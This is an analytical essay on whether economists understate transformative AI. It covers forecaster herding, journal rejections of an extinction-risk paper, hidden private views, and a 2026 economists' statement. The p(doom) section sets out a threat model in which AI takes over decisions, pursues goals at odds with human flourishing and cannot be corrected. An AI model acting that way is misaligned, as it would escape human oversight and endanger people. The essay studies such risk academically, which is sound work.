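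Experience seems to make forecasters bolder, though not always more accurate. Lamont (2002) found that older and more established economic forecasters made more extreme and less accurate forecasts. His result looks more like exaggeration (or perhaps declining skill) than like established forecasters feeling free to say what they believed, since that should have improved their accuracy. Clement and Tse (2005) also found that stock analysts with more experience and a better record were bolder, but in their study bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones and often reflected relevant information.

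Fear for one's job can also push a forecaster away from the consensus. In *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, Yin and Zhang studied analysts competing from 1991 to 2007 for a place on an annual "All-star" list and for rewards within their own firms. Analysts who were behind partway through were more likely than the leaders to make bolder forecasts afterward, especially near the end and if they were inexperienced. *Dynamic forecasting behavior by analysts* (2005) reports that both very poor and very strong performers were bolder than those in the middle, even though the poor performers were the most at risk of losing their jobs. Someone who expects to be fired has little to lose from a wild forecast. The inexperienced analysts whom Hong and colleagues studied may therefore have faced a real penalty for boldness, yet not all have responded to it with caution.

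### Comparing named and anonymous forecasts

If public scrutiny keeps forecasters close to the consensus, their forecasts should differ more when they are anonymous. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters identifies each participant to the public only by a code number. Croushore wrote in 1993 that this should let an economist who expects an extreme outcome, such as 5% growth the next year, say so without worrying about the consensus. He also noted that anonymity may make forecasts less accurate, because forecasters can neither claim credit nor take blame for them.

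Marinovic and colleagues compared the anonymous forecasts with the named ones in the magazine survey, some of which Lamont had collected, and found that the anonymous forecasts were more spread out. This is consistent with named forecasters staying close together for safety, but the wider spread could equally come from carelessness or from differences between the two panels. The same researchers had also estimated that the named forecasters were exaggerating their differences, so if anonymity had made forecasters honest, their forecasts should have moved closer together.

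The anonymous survey also may not change forecasters' behaviour much. People in the industry told the researchers that forecasters often submit the numbers they have already prepared for publication. Preparing a second set takes effort, and the survey's editor, who knows the forecasters' names, might notice the difference.

A better test would match the same economist's named and anonymous forecasts of the same year's growth. If the anonymous forecasts were regularly further from the consensus and no less accurate, that would be good evidence of shading. Marinovic and colleagues thought such matching might be feasible because the anonymous survey had begun to share the composition of its panel with researchers. Without such matching, the comparison gives only weak support to the claim that economists hide radical views.

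### When a penalty for boldness is fair

An unequal penalty may also be reasonable because bold forecasts can indicate a less accurate forecaster. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) found that forecasters who had correctly called extreme outcomes were less accurate overall.

This can happen, for example, in a hypothetical profession with 80 careful forecasters and 20 reckless ones, where a boom comes in one year out of 20. The careful forecasters predict a boom 10% of the time when one is coming and 1% of the time when one isn't. The reckless ones predict a boom in 40% of years, whether or not one is coming.

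When a boom arrives, eight careful forecasters and eight reckless ones will have predicted it. Reckless forecasters therefore make up half of those the newspapers celebrate, compared with a fifth of the profession. In the long run, careful forecasters are wrong in about 5% of years and reckless ones in 41%, so the celebrated group will be wrong about 23% of the time, nearly twice as often as the profession.

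An audience that knew all this, and cared only about who had good judgment, would draw these conclusions from a single forecast:

| Forecast and outcome | Chance that the forecaster is reckless |
|---|---|
| Predicted no boom, and none came | 13% |
| Predicted no boom, but one came | 14% |
| Predicted a boom, and one came | 50% |
| Predicted a boom, but none came | 91% |

The audience starts at 20%, so missing a boom doesn't hurt a forecaster's reputation, while wrongly predicting one nearly destroys it. Critics of economists complain about this unequal penalty, which here involves no prejudice against radical ideas. It can still distort forecasts. A careful forecaster with good evidence of a boom has a strong reason to keep quiet, since the audience will think worse of her for predicting one even if she is right.

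The example applies to AI only if large breaks are as rare as it assumes. If a boom came every other year, the careful forecasters would be wrong 45.5% of the time, because they would miss so many booms, and the reckless ones would be wrong 50% of the time, so caution would improve accuracy only slightly. People who expect transformative AI soon believe that the past rarity of such breaks is a poor guide to this one. Dismissing them as reckless because breaks are rare therefore assumes that they are wrong.

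The argument also relies on forecasters repeatedly making the same kind of forecast. Transformative AI would arrive only once, so nobody will be able to test the people who predicted it correctly on later arrivals. A listener can look at their other forecasts instead. In the example, a boom prediction from a randomly chosen forecaster should raise the chance of a boom from 5% to only about 9%. If she had not predicted a boom in any of the previous ten years, all of them quiet, her first such prediction should raise it to about 33%.

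A radical AI forecast therefore deserves more attention when it comes from someone whose other forecasts have been sober than when it comes from someone who has said "within five years" every year for two decades, and who will look prescient whenever AGI arrives. The 33% figure depends on the sober forecaster spotting this boom as well as she spots others, and a good record on interest rates is limited evidence that she can. Even so, judging AI forecasters on their own records makes more sense than applying one penalty to all of them.

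### How far the evidence carries over to AI

Junior stock analysts have the clearest reason to stay near the consensus. Forecasters who compete for publicity or a ranking have reason to move away from it, and so do analysts who are already failing. Analysts at brokerage houses gain by making optimistic forecasts. None of these studies followed academic economists, whose careers depend much more on journal articles than on forecasts, so the results may not apply to them.

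Bank economists and commercial forecasters are closer to the people in these studies, but their AI forecasts look further ahead than their usual work. Companies report earnings every quarter, and a growth forecast is out of date within two years. Marinovic and colleagues cite studies in which analysts herded more when the horizon was longer and when the environment was more uncertain. AI timelines are both long and uncertain, so these findings fit the theoretical case for a stronger pull toward the consensus in AI forecasts, although an earnings forecast is very different from a date for AGI.

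The recession record is most applicable to AI as a warning against inferring much from what economists don't predict. When they didn't predict a recession a year ahead, that was almost no evidence about whether one was coming, and their failure to predict an AI boom may be similarly uninformative. Someone who ignores the consensus on recessions can still use the fact that they occur in about 12% of years, but there is no such figure for transformative AI.

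## What economics journals accept about advanced AI

Academic economists' careers depend mainly on journal articles, so any penalty for radical views about AI would have to come mostly from editors and referees. That penalty could also affect forecasts by people who never submit to a journal, because central banks and international organisations rely on published research when they project growth.

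### How a referee's standards become a growth forecast

Referees usually expect an empirical paper to have data and a convincing way to tell causation from correlation. Researchers can measure how much faster people write a memo with a chatbot, but they can't collect data on a system that matches people at all cognitive work until one exists. Most published estimates of AI's economic effects therefore start from today's AI.

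The best-known example is *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize that year. He estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.66% over ten years, multiplying the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on each task. Earlier studies suggested that about 20% of tasks were exposed to AI and that firms could profitably automate about 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with existing AI tools implied an average cost saving of about 14.4%.

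If AI could instead halve the cost of half of all tasks, the same multiplication would give 25%, though the method is an approximation for small changes and wouldn't be reliable for one that large. But Acemoglu couldn't have taken those inputs from any experiment. Anyone who expects such AI has to assume the numbers that matter most, and a referee can always object to them.

Other forecasters then reuse the method. In 2024, OECD economists applied a similar framework but assumed faster adoption and larger gains. They estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, roughly four to nine times Acemoglu's figure, but they still modeled AI as a useful tool.

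Policy institutions can discuss outcomes beyond the published numbers. In June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart of possible futures in which AI raised growth slightly, set off an enormous boom or wiped out humanity. Its economists added that they saw little empirical evidence for giving the two extreme scenarios much weight. They applied the same standard of evidence as a journal referee would.

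### Growiec's seven desk rejections

Jakub Growiec, a growth economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics and an adviser to Poland's central bank, has described in detail what happened when he tried to publish on radical AI. In March 2025 he and Klaus Prettner, an economist in Vienna, released a paper about p(doom), slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad.

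Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, split this probability into four parts. Transformative AI, which they defined as AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within a chosen period with probability p1. If it arrives, it takes over the important decisions with probability p2. If it takes over, its goals conflict with human flourishing with probability p3. If they don't conflict at first, p4 is the probability that the AI can't be corrected when something goes wrong later. So:

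p(doom) = p1p2p3 + p1p2(1 − p3)p4

With made-up values of 50%, 50%, 20% and 10%, p(doom) is 7%. Raising p3 from 20% to 60% makes it 16%, and no data set could show which value is better.

The paper's main result is that, under a realistic degree of risk aversion, society should spend a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction. If society can't eliminate that chance, it would often do better not to build transformative AI at all.

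Growiec says that audiences at conferences and seminars received the paper well, but seven journals desk-rejected it, meaning their editors refused it without consulting referees. One was *Futures*, a journal devoted to studying the future, which replied that the topic was outside its scope. Another journal finally sent the paper to two referees and then rejected it.

One referee complained that the probabilities were highly subjective and had no empirical support, and the other said the paper lacked a factual basis. Another objection was that the definitions of alignment (an AI having goals compatible with human flourishing) and corrigibility (an AI remaining open to correction) were too abstract and gave no way to put them into practice. The paper was also criticized as too absolute in assuming that nobody could ever reverse an AI takeover.

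Growiec answered that there are no past cases of superhuman AI causing extinction from which to measure a probability. His central argument didn't depend on a particular probability, because in most circumstances a very small one was enough. This is a good reply to the complaint about subjectivity, but a weaker defence of the paper's claim that current spending on AI safety is vastly insufficient, because people's willingness to pay to remove a risk doesn't show that more research would remove it. The objection about irreversibility was also reasonable. Growiec and Prettner had justified that assumption in a single sentence, which said that AI's abilities grow much faster than human ones.

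Growiec offers two explanations for the rejections. The first is that journals prefer empirical work, which AI makes obsolete almost immediately. In his example, economists may only begin to understand the consequences of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, when people are already using GPT-5. The second explanation is that extinction makes editors uneasy. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, and an editor may feel that a journal would gain nothing from correctly predicting extinction, since nobody would be left to credit it.

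That would be an extreme case of an asymmetric penalty, but it applies only to extinction. A journal that published a correct forecast of 15% growth could still get credit from its readers. Growiec also points out that papers at the centre of a debate get cited whether or not their predictions come true, so even a doom scenario could bring a journal citations.

In later comments, Growiec added that reviewers "hate unfamiliar setups", that editors avoid risk, and that small modifications of established models are much easier to publish. He also thinks that most economists' view of the world excludes a major disruption. If so, referees may reject radical papers because they find them implausible rather than because they fear for their own reputations, but authors would still have an incentive to write about something else.

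Growiec lists the paper as an open-access article in the 2026 volume of *Economic Modelling*, a peer-reviewed journal. In March 2025, one of Growiec and Prettner's stated aims was to assess the probabilities of different outcomes. In the April 2026 version, they call their probabilities "rough numerical guesses", decline to make "any positive predictions" (claims about what will happen, rather than what people should do) and concentrate on what society ought to choose. The referees may or may not have asked for this change. If they did, they accepted the argument about extinction but had the forecast removed.

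### How unusual the rejections were

Economics journals often reject good papers. Card and DellaVigna (2013) found in *Nine Facts about Top Journals in Economics* that the acceptance rate at the five leading journals fell from about 15% in 1990 to 6% in 2012. If a paper had a 6% chance at each of seven journals, all seven would reject it 65% of the time.

Seven desk rejections in a row are more striking, but a paper that looks unsuitable to one editor will probably look unsuitable to the next. If editors desk-rejected half of all submissions at random, a paper would have less than a 1% chance of seven in a row. If instead half of all papers had an 80% chance of desk rejection at each journal and the other half had a 20% chance, editors would still desk-reject half of all submissions, but about one paper in ten would be desk-rejected seven times in a row. The run therefore suggests that something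 about the paper put editors off. It could have been the subject, the speculative method, the choice of journals or the quality of the work.

The case also attracted attention because it went badly. Economists who published papers on AI easily have less reason to write about it, so a collection of such stories would exaggerate how hard it is to publish them.

The wait was not long by the field's standards. Growiec and Prettner (2026) posted the replication files for *The Economics of p(doom)* on 29 May 2026, less than fifteen months after the first public version. By the end of the 1990s, top economics journals were taking 20 to 30 months from submission to acceptance, according to Glenn Ellison's *The Slowdown of the Economics Publishing Process* (2002), though *Economic Modelling* is not in that group.

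Growiec had earlier published *Existential risk from transformative AI* (2024) in another peer-reviewed journal, *Technological and Economic Development of Economy*. He expected transformative AI within one to four decades, so at least one journal had accepted both the topic of extinction and a fairly early timeline from him. His next paper with Prettner, *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), argues that acknowledging extinction risk reduces the incentive to prevent it. In November 2026, Growiec's own list of publications still listed no journal for that paper.

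Extinction may be a bigger obstacle to publication than AI. Another researcher replied to Growiec that about ten papers on transformative AI had passed peer review after many rejections, and that work on surviving a nuclear winter was even harder to publish. Editors are unlikely to see nuclear weapons as science fiction, since they have existed since 1945.

*The Economics of p(doom)* is weak evidence about timelines in particular, because Growiec and Prettner made no forecast of their own for when transformative AI will arrive. They quoted five dates from other sources: 2027 from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2030 from the forecasting site Metaculus, 2033 and 2040 from two models built outside universities, and 2047 from a survey of AI researchers. None of the five came from an economics journal. An economist who needs a date for transformative AI has to look outside those journals,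 and a referee who distrusts the outside sources can treat the date as unsupported.

### The radical papers that did appear

Economists have published serious work on explosive growth for years. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, first released in 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones derived conditions under which automating research would make growth speed up without limit. They also explained why this might not happen. Even if AI does half of a job instantly, output only doubles if the other half takes as long as before.

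William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) appeared in a leading macroeconomics journal. A singularity here is a point after which growth accelerates sharply because machines keep making the economy better at improving itself. Nordhaus listed signs that should appear in the data as a singularity approached, such as accelerating productivity and a rising share of income going to capital, and concluded that it was not near.

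Even a paper about extinction has made it into a top journal. Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), in *American Economic Review: Insights*, weighs faster growth against the chance that AI kills everyone. How much risk is acceptable depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people who are already rich. Jones had no more data on extinction than Growiec did, but he asked how much risk people should accept for a given gain, which an economist can work out without knowing how large the risk is. This may have protected him from the complaint that his probabilities were subjective.

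In 2025 the National Bureau of Economic Research, the main American network of academic economists, assembled a volume called *The Economics of Transformative AI*. Jones's chapter, on how much to spend on reducing AI's existential risk, cited *The Economics of p(doom)* when it was still a working paper, so specialists had evidently read it before any journal published it.

These successes show there is no general taboo, but most of the authors had unusual advantages. Nordhaus won the Nobel prize in 2018 and Aghion in 2025, and Charles Jones is among the best-known growth theorists. The chapter by Aghion and the two Joneses appeared in a conference volume. Growiec describes the 2025 volume as invited, and invited authors don't have to get past an editor who has never heard of them.

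A famous author's name improves a paper's chances with referees. In *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Huber and colleagues asked researchers to review the same finance paper, written by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and a little-known co-author. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the co-author's. If referees treat papers on AI in the same way, a young economist can't infer much about her own chances from Jones's success. She also needs publications for tenure more urgently than he does, so she has more reason to choose a safer subject.

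The papers also differ in what they claim. Aghion and his co-authors described what would follow if AI automated research, and Jones described what would be worth risking if AI brought rapid growth, but they didn't estimate how likely either scenario was by a given year. Nordhaus and Acemoglu did make predictions, but cautious ones. Growiec's 2024 article is a less prominent exception. A policy forecaster reading the best-known papers would find several models of radical outcomes but hardly any probabilities for them, and could take a number directly from the cautious papers.

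### Do reviewers dislike novelty?

Economists have complained about their journals' priorities outside AI too. Akerlof (2020), in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics*, argues that the profession rewards "hard" work, meaning precise and usually mathematical work, and neglects important questions that are difficult to study that way. Akerlof, a Nobel laureate, attributes the bias partly to economists' pride in being more rigorous than other social scientists and partly to how departments judge candidates for promotion. The bias also reinforces itself, because a field that rewards precision attracts people who value it and who later become referees.

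Akerlof's argument applies to only some radical claims about AI. A model in which output becomes infinite is about as precise as economics gets, and journals don't object to its mathematics. It is much harder to be precise about whether AI will soon do research unaided or whether companies will let it make their decisions. Yet those judgments determine whether the model describes the economy of 2035, or any real economy.

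Studies of novelty in science offer similar evidence, with some qualifications. *Bias Against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) examined research articles published in 2001 across the sciences. It counted an article as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier article had cited together. Highly novel articles were more likely than others to rank among the most cited after fifteen years, but not after three, and they tended to appear in less prestigious journals. Their citations also varied more, so an editor who accepted them would have published more highly cited papers and more rarely cited ones. The study covered only published articles, so it can't show how many novel papers were never published.

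Boudreau and others (2016) tested evaluators' judgment more directly in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They randomly assigned 142 researchers to evaluate 150 research proposals at a medical school, without telling them who had written each one. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, but not to slightly novel ones. The evaluators were anonymous and had no stake in the outcome, so fear for their reputations probably doesn't explain the lower scores. They may have found unfamiliar ideas harder to judge, or judged correctly that most of them would fail.

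None of this research was about AI forecasts. It makes Growiec's complaint about unfamiliar setups more believable, but the same findings would apply equally to an original argument that AI will have no effect on growth. A paper can also predict explosive growth with a standard model.

### Cautious predictions in climate science

In *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue that climate scientists tend to underestimate future changes because of professional caution. In their view, the scientific values of restraint, scepticism and moderation make dramatic results feel less credible and lead scientists to demand more evidence for them.

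One of their examples is sea level. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range assumed that the flow of ice into the sea wouldn't speed up further, because scientists couldn't yet model that well enough. The panel said so, but a city planner who copied the range would in effect have treated the omitted rise as zero. In its 2013 report the panel included an estimate for ice flow, and the range rose to about 26 to 82 centimetres.

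The same thing can happen with AI. If an economist leaves out AI-driven research because nobody can measure it, her total is the same as if she had claimed that it would contribute nothing.

Climate scientists also seem to get into more trouble for dramatic errors than for cautious ones. The IPCC's 2007 assessment claimed that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. The panel withdrew the claim in 2010 after a public scandal, and an outside review of its procedures followed. The same assessment's low range for sea level rise caused no comparable trouble.

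Temperature projections have a better record than projections of sea-level rise. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 temperature projections published since 1970 with observed warming and found that 14 matched after adjusting for actual emissions. So caution did not distort every climate forecast, and it seems to have done most harm where scientists lacked a good model of the process. Forecasters of transformative AI have a far weaker model to work from than forecasters of ice flow had in 2007. However, climate scientists knew that ice was flowing into the sea, while economists still disagree about whether AI will ever produce explosive growth. Leaving out ice flow could only lower the projected sea-level rise, but economists may be leaving out obstacles to growth as well as sources of it, so nobody can be equally sure that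 their omissions make their forecasts too low.

Brysse and her colleagues attribute scientists' caution mostly to values that scientists sincerely hold, which would affect what they believe as well as what they publish. If economists' caution has the same source, they would be about as cautious in private.

### The case for demanding evidence

Part of a journal's job is to reject bad papers, and there is plenty of bad speculation about AI. Anyone can build a model in which growth explodes, or never does, by choosing the right parameters. If editors accepted every coherent scenario, readers would have to separate the careful ones from the reckless ones themselves. Growiec also wants to keep peer review, which he considers better at ensuring quality than posting papers online or publishing them in edited books. He thinks economists need a new journal, which would have to be mainstream.

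Published papers can mislead readers who treat them as a poll of economists. Suppose that 100 economists each write a paper forecasting growth under advanced AI, 80 of them at 2.5% and 20 at 10%. The average forecast is 4%. Suppose also that journals publish half of the cautious papers but only one in ten of the radical ones, because the radical papers rely on more guesses about their inputs. That leaves 40 cautious papers and two radical ones, with an average forecast of about 2.9%. Each rejection may have been fair, and no economist has misreported her view, but the average of the published forecasts is more than a percentage point below the average for all 100 economists.

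Growiec fears that policymakers will conclude that economists as a group think transformative AI will never arrive. But a referee can say that an author has not supported her probabilities without claiming that they are too high. And if editors would reject 95% of radical growth forecasts whether or not a boom was coming, the lack of such forecasts in journals should not change anyone's estimate of how likely a boom is.

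## Career risk and private opinion among economists

Economists who expect radical change from AI might keep quiet about it in conversation and interviews as well as in journals. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means publicly stating a view other than one's private one because of social pressure. An economist could do this without publishing a forecast, for example by laughing along when colleagues joke about AGI. If many economists do this, a count of public statements will underestimate how many hold radical views.

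### How a shared view can stay hidden

People often decide whether to speak by looking at how many others already have. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

Suppose all ten economists in a department privately expect AGI within ten years. The first will say so even if nobody else has, the second once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for all nine. The first economist speaks, then the second, then the third, until all ten have spoken.

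If only the second economist's threshold changes, from 1 to 2, the first still speaks, but everyone else waits for at least two people to speak, so nobody joins in. A visitor would hear from one economist instead of ten, although nobody's private view has changed and nine of the ten are just as willing to speak as before.

One person could also reverse the result. If the tenth economist spoke regardless, there would be two voices, which is enough for the second and third economists to speak, and the rest would follow. Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone.

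The model shows how economists could be hiding a common view, but not that they are. The visitor would also hear only one economist say AGI is near if the other nine thought it was centuries away. A sudden wave of agreement would not prove that everyone had agreed all along either, because once eight colleagues have declared that AGI is near, a ninth who doubts it may find it easier to go along.

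### What advocates report about private views

In *Economists, mobilize*, posted no later than 10 July 2026, Joel Becker, a former economist who works at METR, urged economists to set off a "preference cascade" of this kind. He wanted them to work on questions such as how soon AI could greatly speed up AI research, and to press their colleagues to do the same. He acknowledged that colleagues might think them cranks, but thought the risk "clearly worth it", partly because he expected the colleagues' view to become untenable soon. In a footnote, he wrote that he knew tenured professors at top-ten departments who "privately agree".

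The argument they agree with comes from Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR who used to work at OpenAI. As Becker quotes it, the argument is that there is a more than 10% chance that AI will do better than people at almost every non-physical task within a decade, and that society has never faced a shock like that, so economists should treat it as urgently as the Second World War or COVID.

Someone can accept that probability and still think AGI is most likely decades away. The median answers from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, close to Cunningham's figure, so the professors may have much the same timelines as the panel. They would then differ from most of their colleagues more in believing that economists should treat AI as an emergency than in when they expect AGI.

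If Becker's report is accurate, at least a few senior economists take AI more seriously than they say publicly, but we can't tell from it how many. If each of the ten departments had 30 tenured economists, six who confided in him would be 2% of the total. Becker, a METR researcher, is also more likely to hear from economists who agree with him than from those who find the subject tiresome, and some may overstate their agreement to be polite.

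Fear for their careers is also a weaker explanation for the professors' silence, because tenure gives them the most job security of any economists. They may fear embarrassment more than losing their jobs, or they may agree with Cunningham but not feel strongly enough to change what they work on.

Cunningham describes his change of mind in *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft from 2026. He felt odd writing it because he expected his friends to ask why he was wasting his time, the economists because the ideas were obviously wrong and the AI people because they were obviously right. This is some evidence that economists expect ridicule for talking about AGI, although he wrote the draft anyway.

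But he also wrote that he had worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking himself what would happen if computers could do everything people can. He had not yet formed a radical view to hide. His account fits a habit of thought better than a fear of looking like a crank, since the question would have been an ordinary one at OpenAI.

Once Cunningham did ask the question, he put AGI into a standard growth model. He defined it as AI that can do every human task, including physical work through robots, and assumed 100 million human-equivalent AI workers whose number doubles every year. In a model where labour earns two thirds of national income, doubling the effective workforce multiplies output by 2^(2/3), an increase of about 59%. The draft gives the increase as one third, which is too low for this formula. As investment adds machines and buildings, growth approaches a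 doubling of output every year until land, energy or minerals run short.

Slow adoption would not prevent the boom. Even if companies took 20 years to close half the gap between what they produced and what AI made possible, output would more than double within five years, because potential output would have grown 32-fold.

The usual objection is that some essential tasks would still need people and would hold back everything else. Cunningham replies that AI which leaves such tasks to people is not AGI as he defines it. That answers the objection, but it also means that many economists who forecast modest growth could accept his model and still expect AI to fall short of his definition for decades. The model doesn't predict when AGI will arrive, and Cunningham allows that it may be centuries away. His case for urgency therefore depends on the 10% probability, for which the growth model provides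 no support.

### Economists who leave for AI organisations

Some economists who take advanced AI seriously have left their universities, at least temporarily. Google hired Alexander Imas from Chicago, and Anthropic hired Anton Korinek from Virginia and Charles (Chad) Jones from Stanford. Jones had already published a paper on extinction in a leading journal. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that all three were on leave from their universities in July 2026, as was OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji of Duke. In June, The Economist's *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists* (2026) reported that most academic economists seemed "oddly uninterested" in AI's effects and that the field was shifting away from universities.

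A few departures hardly change the average opinion of a large profession. If 50 of 1,000 academic economists expect transformative AI soon and ten of those 50 leave, the share who expect it falls from 5% to about 4%.

Departures could have a much larger effect on what economists say in public, because the people who leave may be the ones most willing to speak. In the original department of ten, the first economist would speak even if nobody else had. If that economist takes a job at an AI company, the other nine stay silent, because each is waiting for someone else to speak. Students would then hear nothing about AGI from their teachers, and journal editors would have a harder time finding sympathetic referees.

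The profession may not have driven out the economists who joined AI companies. Tiku lists what attracts academics to these companies: better pay and perhaps stock options, access to data and computing power, and a chance to work on what the companies describe as the world's most urgent problem. Before they moved, Imas, Jones and Korinek had all published research on highly advanced AI while working at their universities, which can take them back.

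Economists also keep speaking publicly after they leave. Jones joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI as an independent expert in the same month, and a company job can bring a larger audience than a university seminar. But colleagues may discount what an economist says about AI while an AI company is paying him, so he may no longer count toward those colleagues' thresholds.

Companies may also restrict what he can say. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI firms, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers wouldn't let them publish. He didn't name the companies, so nobody can check the claim or tell whether the employers found the papers too alarming or too mild. A company could want its economists to make bold claims about what AI can do but reassure people about jobs. That July, for example,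 Google published a report finding that AI was helping workers rather than replacing them.

The prospect of such a job could also influence economists who stay in academia. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor who has pledged never to work for a big technology company, said that most people on his old floor at MIT had some idea of a future at Anthropic. He was describing AI researchers, but an economist who hoped to follow Jones or Korinek would also have less reason to hide an interest in AGI than one who hoped only for tenure.

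### The "We Must Act Now" statement

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a short statement that AI might transform the economy. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists the organisers as Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Korinek and Cunningham. Within days nearly 2,000 people had signed, including Paul Krugman on the left and Tyler Cowen on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*.

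The statement makes three claims. First, AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". Second, this "could" transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, bringing risks such as large-scale job losses and opportunities such as much higher living standards. Third, economists, policymakers and technology leaders "must act now" to understand these changes and build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" needed to steer AI so that it complements people.

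John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, responded on X with "You must be kidding". He objected to the idea that policymakers should steer AI before they had any idea what they were doing. On a Cato Institute podcast, he said he was a little embarrassed for the economists who had signed. He thought economists should first identify a market failure and then show that regulation could fix it, and that the signers had done neither. He also suspected that some of them wanted more money for their own research.

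Cochrane did not think it was embarrassing to expect a lot from AI. He hoped it would be one of the defining technologies of the age. He pointed out that even the biggest past technologies had never produced growth of 10 or 15%, but added that people would be lucky if AI did.

Other economists and commentators who refused to sign had similar complaints. Andrew McAfee, who has written about technology with Brynjolfsson for 15 years, explained in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* that he found "may" too timid for the claim that AI would become radically more powerful. He doubted that AI would transform the economy in an unprecedented way by 2030, but he objected mainly to the call for new guardrails before anyone knew what the effects would be. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) wrote in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* that he wanted to know exactly what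 the proposed actions were.

Daron Acemoglu's signature was more surprising than any of the refusals, because he had made one of the best-known cautious forecasts of AI's effects. Three weeks earlier, Lichtenberg (2026) had reported in *Fortune* that Acemoglu still expected AI to raise productivity by only about 0.55% and GDP by 1 to 1.5% over the next decade. He signed because he wanted to change the direction of AI. He wrote on X that the industry's focus on AGI was in effect "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work", and that steering AI must therefore be "a first priority". Recent advances had also made him more worried about near-term disruption, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *We are driving in the fog*. An economist can want governments to redirect AI without expecting it to produce much growth.

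### Whether signing carried any risk

The long list of signers could mean that economists no longer risk much by making radical claims about AI. Under the threshold model, people voice a hidden view once enough others have done so. The organisers gathered more than 200 names before publishing any, so nobody had to go first, and anyone who was waiting for 200 others could then join. Critics mostly attacked the proposed response to AI rather than mocking the idea that AI might transform the economy.

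Some signers had something to lose. Buie-Moltz (2026), in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*, reports that Roshni Raveendhran, an assistant professor at Virginia's business school, was among the first to sign. Assistant professors usually don't have tenure, but signing was probably easier for her because she studies technology and the future of work at the school where Korinek teaches. Ethier (2026), in *Dozens Of B-School Profs Warn*, found that the 40 business-school professors on the first list were mostly specialists in AI, labour markets, innovation or entrepreneurship, and that none was a current dean. Economists in unrelated fields might puzzle their colleagues more by signing, or they might just care less about the issue.

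The statement's wording offers a simpler explanation for the number of signers. Silicon Canals pointed out that it relies on "may" and "could" and gives no timetable for AI's capabilities and no forecast of employment. Someone who thought a transformation had a 2% chance could sign it honestly. If nothing unusual has happened by 2036, no signer will have been wrong, so none can be penalised for a failed radical forecast. Axios attributed the broad agreement to the organisers' decision to keep the statement "tight and vague". Cunningham gives a probability of more than 10% in his own argument, but the statement he helped to organise gives none.

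A signature on such a mild statement is therefore weak evidence about the signer's timeline. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one in five economists expects AGI within ten years, and that 60% of this group and 40% of the rest would sign. A signature then raises the probability that an economist belongs to the group from 20% to only 27%. Now suppose the statement were instead that AGI is more likely than not by 2036, and that 30% of the group and 2% of the rest would sign. Far fewer economists would sign, but each signature would raise the probability to 79%.

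Acemoglu signed without making a radical forecast, so the statement's vague wording explains his signature much better than a fall in the penalty for such forecasts does. Both explanations could still be true, since economists may have become freer to say that a transformation is possible but still face a risk if they predict one. Measuring that change would have required offering the same economists the same statement several years earlier.

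The growth from 200 to nearly 2,000 signers is also weak evidence of a cascade among economists. Publicity would have attracted people who had never hidden their views, and the signers included technology figures such as Reid Hoffman and Eric Schmidt.

Some of the organisers and signers also had ties to the AI industry. Stanford Digital Economy Lab disclosed in its announcement that Korinek was on leave at Anthropic. Buie-Moltz reported that his title there was head of Transformative AI Economic Studies, and CDO Magazine reported that he had joined in March. Brynjolfsson and McAfee had co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps organisations understand how AI is changing them. Cunningham had worked for OpenAI. Signers included OpenAI's chief financial officer, Google's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and several of Anthropic's economists, all in a personal capacity.

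An Anthropic economist risks little at work by signing a statement that AI may become radically more powerful, so signatures from economists with these ties are no evidence that university departments have become more tolerant of that view. Signatures from academics without such ties are better evidence, and those from junior academics are better still, because ridicule could harm their careers more than a Nobel laureate's.

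### What economists said afterwards

If the statement had made economists more willing to state radical views, their forecasts should have become bolder in the following months, but Acemoglu's did not. In an essay that autumn, he kept his forecast that AI would take over about 5% of what people do and raise GDP by about 1.5% in ten years, Inc. Russia reported. He conceded that AI models had improved faster than he expected, but thought his forecast was holding up because few applications were easy to adopt and also changed how companies worked.

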